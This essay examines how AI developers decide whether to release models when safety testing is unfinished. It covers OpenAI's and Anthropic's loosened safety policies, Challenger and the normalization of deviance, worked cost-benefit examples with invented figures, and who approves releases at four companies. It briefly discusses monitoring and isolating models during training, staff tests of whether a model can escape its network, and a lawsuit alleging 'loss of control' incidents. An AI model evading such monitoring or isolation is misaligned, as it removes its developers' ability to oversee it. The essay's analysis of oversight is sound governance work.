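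Anthropic's current policy routinely allows some delay in publishing risk assessments. The company publishes a general risk report every three to six months instead of with each model, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The longer schedule may produce better reports, but staff can be using a model before outsiders learn how the company assessed it.

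Safety rules can also be late. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the document dated back to 2023.

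When OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, it still linked to the 2025 version. The same post set out safeguards for critical capabilities, so OpenAI could argue that it had specified them. But it specified them for a model it already had and released two days later. A company in that position has a strong incentive to choose safeguards that the model can meet.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases.

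### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
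- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model, refusing the request only sends the attacker to a competitor. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is just as capable and as easy to use. If it is slower, more expensive or worse at the dangerous task, OpenAI's safeguards still prevent some attacks.

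Critics objected to the clause's effect on everyone's incentives. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone".

The conditions partly address this objection, because OpenAI cannot use the clause secretly and must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival that prompted the change. But suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%. The requirement to stay stronger than the rival would, on its own, let OpenAI drop to 61%. If another developer then appeared with 30%, OpenAI could drop again. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory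 Group must also consider rivals' releases whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival could influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally used the clause.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. It said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

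Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that general promise. The newest version found, 3.4 of July 8, promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which broadly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
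- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

The policy therefore does not commit Anthropic to any delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut testing is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations. It added this statement in April, after readers found the February version unclear.

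Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Models had approached its thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. It also argues that if only the careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace.

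thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. Anthropic did change the policy openly, and it offered more detailed risk reports in return. Outsiders may now learn more about a gap in its safeguards, but they have lost the general promise that a serious gap would stop the work.

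Other companies still had such promises when METR compared twelve safety policies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, though both counts include Anthropic's old policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules because neither wanted to be the only one held back. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits that would require every developer to show its safeguards were adequate before building more capable AI. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

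### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

An organisation can also lower its standards without deciding to. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped.

NASA had seen O-ring damage on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Engineers investigated, added a heat-resistant putty and made other fixes, and the shuttle kept returning safely. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, objected that the forecast was too cold for the rings, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

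A presidential commission blamed the accident on flawed decision-making, and its report gave the impression that managers under pressure had knowingly broken rules to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same assumption. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she describes closely studying the three most controversial apparent violations and finding that the managers had complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

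Over several years, NASA came to accept damage that it would have rejected at the start, through a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Each time engineers found unexpected damage, NASA reviewed it, formally accepted the risk and launched again. The next review then started from the damage already accepted, and no single step looked reckless.

The main criticism of this account is that it excuses people. If the culture made the decision seem normal, nobody appears responsible for it. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) argues that working in an organisation increases a person's obligations, because the organisation extends the consequences of each decision. At least some of the people involved also saw the danger and resisted. Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes an insider who refused to sign a document because "it was too much risk to take".

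Vaughan's explanation and this criticism can both be right, since explaining why a bad decision seemed normal does not determine who should be held responsible for it. A signed acceptance record makes clear who is responsible, but it does not stop the drift by itself. NASA formally accepted the O-ring risk repeatedly, much as the US Navy kept approving waivers before its 2017 collisions. To prevent drift, reviewers need to compare each new exception with the original standard instead of with the last exception.

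### Signs that exceptions are becoming normal

A board, an employee or an outside reviewer can look for four signs:

- **Repeated waivers.** One exception may be bad luck. If three releases in a row need the same one, the exception has become the real standard.
- **Unfinished tests carried over.** Reviewers can compare promised completion dates with actual ones. A developer may reasonably drop a test when it withdraws the old model, but if the same test is missing for the new one, the gap is still open.
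- **Reports written after release.** A company may finish its analysis before the launch and publish it later. If staff finished the analysis after the launch, nobody could have used it to decide whether to launch.
- **Absence of accidents cited as evidence.** Reviewers should ask how many uses the claim covers, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

The shuttle's record illustrates the last sign. Before the Challenger accident, it had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if each flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about an 8% chance of completing all 24 safely. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared relying on past success to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no evidence that the next is safe.

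Outsiders can easily compare the dates of a report and a release, but they need internal records to count waivers and unfinished tests. Employees have better access to this kind of information. OpenAI lets staff request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive material. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and that reviewer could check whether tests the company promised the year before are still outstanding.

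## Comparing the options with numbers

Before launch, a developer has to choose whether to delay, restrict the deployment, test more, or launch with a recorded gap in assurance. A rough calculation can help show what the choice depends on. The example below and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test a new model but has only three before the planned launch. Testers find nothing serious in the first three weeks, but the safety staff still think there is a 2% chance that the model has a serious fault, such as a weakness that lets attackers take over customers' accounts. If the fault exists, the remaining three weeks of tests have a 60% chance of leading to a fix.

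### When a delay pays for itself

On average, a delay is worth its cost when:

p × q × L > C × d

- p is the chance that the model has a serious fault.
- q is the chance that the extra testing finds the fault, if there is one, and the developer then fixes it.
- L is the loss avoided by fixing the fault before launch.
- C is the cost of each week of delay.
- d is the number of weeks.

If each week costs $50 million, three weeks cost $150 million. The chance that the delay prevents a loss is 2% × 0.6, or 1.2%. If the loss would be $20 billion, the delay is worth $240 million and the developer should wait. If the loss would be $5 billion, the delay is worth only $60 million. The delay's value equals its cost when the loss would be $12.5 billion.

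The developer has to define L carefully. If it launches on time and finishes the tests afterwards, it will find the same faults three weeks later, so L includes only the harm done before the late fix. For an open-weight model, L also includes all the harm after that. If the developer has no working method for finding the fault, q is zero and no delay is worthwhile.

### Four options compared

Comparing the other options requires a few more invented figures. Under a restricted release, the developer gives only a small group access for three weeks while it finishes the tests. This cuts the harm in that period by 90% and costs $30 million a week in lost business. Alternatively, the developer can spend $20 million on extra automated tests before the planned date, launch on time and finish the slower tests later. The automated tests catch only half as many faults before launch, so q falls to 0.3.

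The table shows how much better or worse each option is, in millions of dollars, than a full release with a recorded gap, assuming a loss of $20 billion.

| Option | Cost | Share of loss avoided if the fault exists | p = 0.2% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 150 | 60% | −126 | −30 | 90 | 810 |
| Restricted release | 90 | 54% | −68 | 18 | 126 | 774 |
| Automated testing | 20 | 30% | −8 | 40 | 100 | 460 |
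| Full release, recorded gap | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best if p is below about 0.3%, automated testing from there to about 1.5%, restricted release from 1.5% to 5%, and delay above 5%. If the loss is $5 billion, each of these limits is four times as high, so the best choice at a p of 2% changes from restricted release to automated testing.

At 2% and $20 billion, delay is better than full release, but restricted release is better than both, so a developer that considered only whether to wait would have missed the best option. Combining options doesn't always help. Adding the automated tests to the restricted release would cost $20 million but avoid only another $12 million of expected loss, because the restriction already prevents most of the harm those tests would prevent.

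A restricted release can also let defenders use the model to repair their systems before attackers get it, a benefit the table leaves out. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled a developer that chooses how many weeks of early access to give defenders and incurs a penalty for each week. They simulated four transitions from one model to a stronger one, and giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 12 weeks if defenders had one software flaw to fix and 24 if they had two. The actual gap between its announcement and the release of its public successor was nine weeks.

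The best head start gets shorter as the cost of delay rises, and Landolt and colleagues chose a cost within the range where a limited head start is the best option. Their estimates of what each model could do came from an AI model simulating a panel of five experts. Their result gives good reason to consider a head start but is a weak basis for choosing its length.

### What a test is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before deciding. In the invented case, the three extra weeks of tests are worth $240 million if the loss is $20 billion. A perfect test, one that led to a fix for every serious fault, would be worth p × L, or $400 million.

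*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which proposes a way to choose AI projects, treats the value of perfect information as only an upper limit on what an experiment is worth, and calls for a separate estimate for each experiment. The upper limit is sometimes enough to make a decision. If the loss is $5 billion, even a perfect test is worth only $100 million, less than the $150 million cost of delay, so the developer does not need to argue about q.

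Information is worth nothing if it cannot change what anyone does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves this for a company that tests an AI system already in use. If the company cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, it pays for the tests and gains nothing. Likewise, a developer gets little from finishing its tests before launch if it will release the same model on the same day whatever the results.

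Test results also lose value with age. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI job interviewer from March to August 2026 and found that its reliability shifted even between recorded updates. By their rough estimate, after about five weeks a score could be off by as much as the largest change they had seen from an update. In a six-week test plan, the earliest results would be about that old at launch. This matters less if the developer freezes the model and its tools during a delay.

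### When to stop testing

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades. In 1980 Okumoto and Goel published a formula for the cheapest time to release a program, which Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate. It assumes that testers find many faults at first and fewer as they go on. After t weeks they have found a × (1 − e^(−bt)) faults, where a is the total number and b is how quickly they find them. They should stop when another week of testing costs as much as it saves:

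t = (1/b) × ln(a × b × s / c)

Here s is the extra cost of dealing with a fault after release instead of before, and c is the weekly cost of testing, including the cost of delay. Suppose a program has 100 faults, b is 0.25, and each week of testing costs $50 million. If a fault costs $10 million more to deal with after release, the developer should test for 6.4 weeks. If it costs $4 million more, 2.8 weeks are enough. At $2 million or less, the cheapest choice is not to test. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that a very high cost of delay has the same effect.

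The formula treats all faults as equally serious and assumes that engineers fix every fault they find without creating new ones. Neither assumption suits AI models well, because one rare fault may matter more than a thousand common ones, and retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others. *Integrating Human Learning Factors and Bayesian Analysis Into Software Reliability Growth Models* (Fang, Ma and Kuo, 2025) allows for imperfect repairs and uses Bayesian analysis, which revises an initial estimate as test results arrive.

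Earlier models also leave out testing after release. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* includes it for software custom-built for large organisations. It finds that this testing lowers the expected cost and makes an earlier release worthwhile, while the software still becomes more reliable over its lifetime. This result supports releasing with a recorded gap when the developer can still repair the product in time.

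According to Nagaraju and Fiondella, most formulas of this kind are unused or untested. They applied the 1980 formula to data from a project with 397 faults, updating the estimate with each new batch. Releasing as soon as the formula favoured it would have cost 21% more than releasing on the best date in hindsight. Waiting for another 20 updates would have reduced the excess to about 5%. A developer should therefore be wary of releasing at the first favourable result.

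The developer in the invented case can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop delaying. If testing during the three extra weeks finds nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls from 2% to about 0.8%. With a potential loss of $20 billion, another three weeks of equally good tests would be worth about $97 million but still cost $150 million, so the developer should launch.

Statistical stopping rules can also shorten the tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. In nine trials, it would have cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% and led to equivalent overall conclusions. If half of the developer's three missing weeks consisted of such runs, a 57% reduction would shorten the delay by about six days and save $43 million. When a model succeeds less than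 1% of the time, the tool uses a much more cautious stopping rule to avoid missing a rare dangerous success. None of the nine trials involved successes that rare, so the reduction may be smaller in a search for rare faults.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests a developer needs from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and a model is equally likely to be unsafe, causing harm in 1% of trials, or safe, causing harm in 0.5%. The developer then needs 915 trials without harm before it should release. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs 92,097. By the same formula, making the unsafe release 1,000 times as bad as the delay would raise the 915 only to about 1,370. The number of trials therefore depends much more on how rare the harm is than on exactly how bad the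 unsafe release would be.

### Who supplies the numbers

The main weakness of these calculations is that their inputs are guesses. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 comparable launches without a serious fault to show that p is below 1%, and no AI developer has such a record. Scores from human reviewers can also mislead. In Zhang and Esposito's study, one reviewer was so much stricter than the other that the interviewer's average scores stopped rising when the stricter one joined, even though the interviewer was still improving.

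The people who want the release often also estimate p. If they put it at 1% instead of 2%, the $20 billion case goes from favouring delay by $90 million to favouring full release by $30 million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step towards a disaster, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. The developer can also agree on L and C before the results arrive. The assessors then only have to judge whether p is above 1.25%, the level above which delay is better than full release.

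L depends on whose losses count. If the developer would pay only a tenth of a $20 billion loss, the delay is worth $24 million to the developer but $240 million to everyone together. Similarly, C should include what users lose by waiting, as well as the developer's lost sales.

Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses. The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $20 billion like a certain loss of $400 million, but a company might survive losing $400 million and not $20 billion, and compensation cannot undo a death. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) explains that waiting also preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. The basic formula omits the value of that option, so it undervalues a delay before an irreversible release.

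Some harm can still occur during a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models open-weight releases and counts the harm that builds up both before and after release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should schedule a fixed period of extra safety research. Doing the research early protects more of the later development. Postponing it is worthwhile only if stronger models will make the research more productive and the early findings would have lost value by then. Even then, the risk in the meantime may be too high.

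### Fixed thresholds

A developer or regulator can set a risk limit in advance instead of calculating at each launch. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. People then decide what is acceptable before they know which answer would delay them, as they do with a nuclear plant's repair deadlines. But they can still distort their risk estimate to fit the limit.

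The limit may also be wrong. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Capability thresholds are easier to check, because testers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm. But these thresholds can miss the real danger or become outdated. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to help set them.

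A limit that changes as evidence arrives is less likely to become outdated. Koh and Sanguanmoo studied a regulator that caps how fast a company can expand a technology and adjusts the cap as it learns more. They proved that adjusting the cap this way gives society the best worst-case result, even if the company knows more than the regulator and does not bear all the harm. But the regulator needs its own estimates of the benefits and dangers to set the cap. The proof also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back, which fits open-weight models better than models a developer can withdraw.

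### A fixed floor, then a calculation

A developer can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum level of safety that no commercial benefit can outweigh, and using the calculation only for options that meet it. British nuclear regulators do roughly this. They treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* also applies fixed vetoes before it calculates the value of a project.

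In the invented case, the floor might require the developer to finish testing whether its system helps with biological weapons before any public release. If those tests are among the missing ones, the floor rules out full release even if the staff put p at 0.1%. If the missing tests only concern billing errors, the developer can use the calculation.

Above the floor, the developer can still give safety extra weight, as the British rule does. Suppose it counts each dollar of avoided loss as three dollars. With p at 2% and a loss of $5 billion, restricted release is then $72 million better than full release, automated testing $70 million better and delay $30 million better. Without the extra weight, only automated testing was better than full release. The $2 million gap between the top two is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so the developer should treat them as tied and choose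 between them on other grounds, such as which is easier to reverse.

The floor should consist of things others can check, such as finished tests and working safeguards. If the floor only required p to be below 1%, whoever supplied p could decide whether it applied. The developer can review the floor on a set date to keep it current, but any relaxation should not apply to a model already waiting for release.

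## Who decides on a release in AI companies

Whether a developer relies on a calculation or a fixed minimum, someone has to apply the result and approve the launch. Four companies' published rules describe how they do this. OpenAI's are in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which in May 2026 the company still called the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's are in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each have a 2025 framework, and METR's December 2025 comparison covers both.

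At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of its directors.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in reports on the model's abilities and its safeguards | In-house experts, in a risk report | Staff, including testers from outside the team that built the model | Staff, who assess the model before and after adding safeguards |
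| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody formally; colleagues comment on the draft | Not specified | Staff, who must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Can block or delay | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust, if the case rests heavily on comparison with rivals | The same governance body | The same executives |
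| Can overrule | Board | No special procedure | Not specified | Not specified, though the board has oversight |
| Is told | Safety and Security Committee; staff who ask for a summary | Board, Trust and at least 200 employees; the public gets an edited version | Governments, in some serious cases | Board and internal auditors, through their oversight |

### OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group first reviews a report on what a model can do. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model needs safeguards, the group reviews a second report and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards. It is supposed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

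OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated deputy makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any residual risk. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has final say within the group. Members who want another term therefore depend on being reappointed by the leaders whose plans they review.

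Leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule sensibly stops reviewers from blocking a launch just by not finishing, which would give them a veto they never had to justify. But reviewers are also likely to be late when they are short of staff or the evidence is unusually hard to interpret, and the rule lets the chief executive go ahead without their advice in those cases too.

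The chief executive must still follow the framework's other requirements, including adequate safeguards for any model with High or Critical abilities. The board can reverse a decision or order a different one. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over safety concerns. In October 2025 it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk limits allowed it. These powers are strong, but a release does not normally need the committee's approval, so the committee has to step in to stop one.

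OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, adds little to this decision path and refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the European Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes, but OpenAI does not specify whether that board could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved.

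### Stage reviews and safety cases

Reviewers look for different evidence in each of the two safety reviews OpenAI introduced in November 2026. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product.

The review before staff start using a model fills a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release publicly, but it covers systems used only by staff mainly when they can act on their own and are a substantial advance. Previously, an ordinary new model could have reached thousands of employees without a formal review under the framework.

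The Safety Advisory Group's future role is less clear. OpenAI wrote in November that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews public releases as a standard step. OpenAI promised in August to revise that framework, and will need to specify in the new version whether the group must see every case.

Safety cases could give the reviewers an argument to judge, with evidence for each step, instead of a list of test results. A reviewer can easily overlook a test that is missing from a list, but in a safety case the missing test leaves a step visibly short of evidence. For example, the claim "the model cannot reach the internet during training" might rest on an inspection of the network and an attempt by staff to escape from it. If staff never made the attempt, the reviewer could see that half the evidence for the claim was missing.

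OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Even an imperfect safety case would help a company that is short of testers, as long as reviewers can send back an incomplete one.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree, though requiring approval from both suggests that either could hold up a release.

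The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They receive the report and the internal comments, so they can see whether staff thought the evidence was weak. They must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk from AI high and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. Requiring a second approval here is sensible, because a company in a race can easily persuade itself that its rivals are worse.

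According to Anthropic, the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to ask for an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. A review is required if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of the company if they protect confidential information.

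But the review can come after the decision. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive up to 37 days after the board received the report, and by then the chief executive and the officer would normally have approved it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

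Anthropic also releases models between risk reports. In those periods, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy does not define that term. For models used only by staff, the next report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment and another in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the company's risk analysis.

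### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the release decision to a body rather than a person. If a model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds, general release must wait until the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds its safety case adequate. In documents accompanying its 2025 models, Google DeepMind said its Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions. Outsiders can therefore identify the council responsible, but not which members favoured a release.

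Microsoft comes closer to naming an individual. Executives responsible for its AI governance programme receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium. The executives decide whether to approve the release, but they can delegate that decision, and the framework sets no minimum seniority for the delegate. Under the Pentagon's rules for equipment hazards, by contrast, a programme manager cannot accept a high risk, even when more senior officials are busy.

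### Money, dates and unfinished tests

None of the four companies specifies in its rules who sets the release date. OpenAI makes the chief executive or a deputy responsible for providing the resources its framework needs, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend longer-term investments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer monitors whether resources are sufficient, but the policy does not give the officer a budget or the power to demand one. Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not assign responsibility for resources in their frameworks.

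This omission matters because the launch date and the budget largely determine how big the shortfall is. If a product team announces a launch in three weeks and the tests need six, the team has created a shortfall before the reviewers get involved. The reviewers can recommend a delay, but they then have to argue against a plan that customers and investors may already know about.

The companies also have no explicit rule on who must be told when tests are unfinished. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group should learn of a serious gap from the limitations listed in the report on safeguards. At Anthropic, the board should learn of one from the internal comments it receives. Microsoft's executives see the results of its assessments and could notice what was missing if they read carefully. Each of these routes depends on somebody recognising that the gap is important. A rule that staff must list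 every planned test they did not finish would require less judgement.

OpenAI has promised to update the report it prepares under the European rules if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that raise the risk, and a serious incident. A bad result from a test that was unfinished at launch should logically count as well.

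What happens when the reviewers run out of time varies with the case:

- **OpenAI:** Automated tests must come before release, but the chief executive can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Since November, a model also needs a safety review to move to the next stage.
- **Anthropic:** A late outside review does not stop a release. If the board and the Trust have to approve the risk report, their silence does.
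- **Google DeepMind:** A model known to have reached a threshold has to wait for approval. The rule does not settle what happens if the tests that would reveal this are unfinished.
- **Microsoft:** A release needs approval from the executives or their delegates, but they can give it without a further independent review.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious monitoring alerts sets a stricter default, because work stops when there is uncertainty. The company could apply the same rule to releases, keeping a model at its current stage until the Safety Advisory Group has given its advice. A fixed deadline would prevent the group from stalling.

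### What the law requires

All four companies have signed the European Union's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter goes further on responsibility than their own frameworks do. Under the chapter, signatories should assign four tasks. Senior executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk management, and must not also be responsible for the business activities that create the risk. A board committee or independent body oversees the process, and somebody such as the head of internal audit checks that it works.

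The Code also requires a signatory's management to make sure that the people with these tasks have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. It covers time separately, with a benchmark of 20 business days. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Under these rules, an unfinished assessment should stop a European release, but the developer has considerable freedom to decide what a full assessment includes.

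OpenAI's public framework names the two responsible subsidiaries but not any executives for the Code's four roles. OpenAI may still have assigned those roles, since the framework is a summary of a fuller document.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is less prescriptive. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as METR quotes the law. They must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance they use to ensure that staff follow the framework. The law does not require them to name a responsible person or set a minimum testing budget. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

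Under California law, a developer that publishes a rule and then breaks it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply, so its commitment not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk may be enforceable there. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for staff who believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, and to share their reports with directors at least once a quarter. An employee who knows that important tests are unfinished could use the channel to reach the board without going through the chief executive, but directors might not see the report until after the release.

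These laws hold companies responsible, not individual decision-makers. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused it of having a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

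### The case for one named person

Some people would go further and make a single person answerable for each release. The most obvious advantage is speed. If a model is breaking into another company's systems, a manager with clear authority can order a stop before a committee can meet. Speed matters less for a launch planned months ahead, but even then a committee may put off an unpleasant decision until it is too late to change the plan.

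One argument for giving one person control of the launch date, the testing budget and the release decision is that someone then has to decide how to handle a shortfall in testing. If a product head sets the date and a finance head sets the budget, a safety head may discover that the tests will not fit. Each of them may have acted reasonably, and nobody chose to release an untested model. A person who controlled all three would have to choose between delaying the launch, spending more on testing, and releasing the model with a recorded gap in testing, though they might still choose badly.

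A named person also finds it harder to avoid responsibility for a release decision. Suppose a seven-member committee receives a long report with a list of missing tests in the appendix. If each member independently has a 30% chance of reading the appendix, the chance that nobody reads it is about 8%. If each member assumes that somebody else will read it, and their individual chance falls to 10%, the chance that nobody reads it rises to 48%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a committee can do better than one careful person if its members check the evidence themselves, and much worse if they rely on each other to do so.

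The strongest form of the argument for making one person responsible for releases still allows others to block them. A company could require one named executive to approve each release and let a separate board committee stop it. The executive could not blame the committee for an approval, because the committee can only block releases.

### Britain's experiment with bankers

Britain has tried personal responsibility on a large scale in banking. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires banks to write down what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators must approve people before they take the most important jobs. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for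 the area where it happened if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

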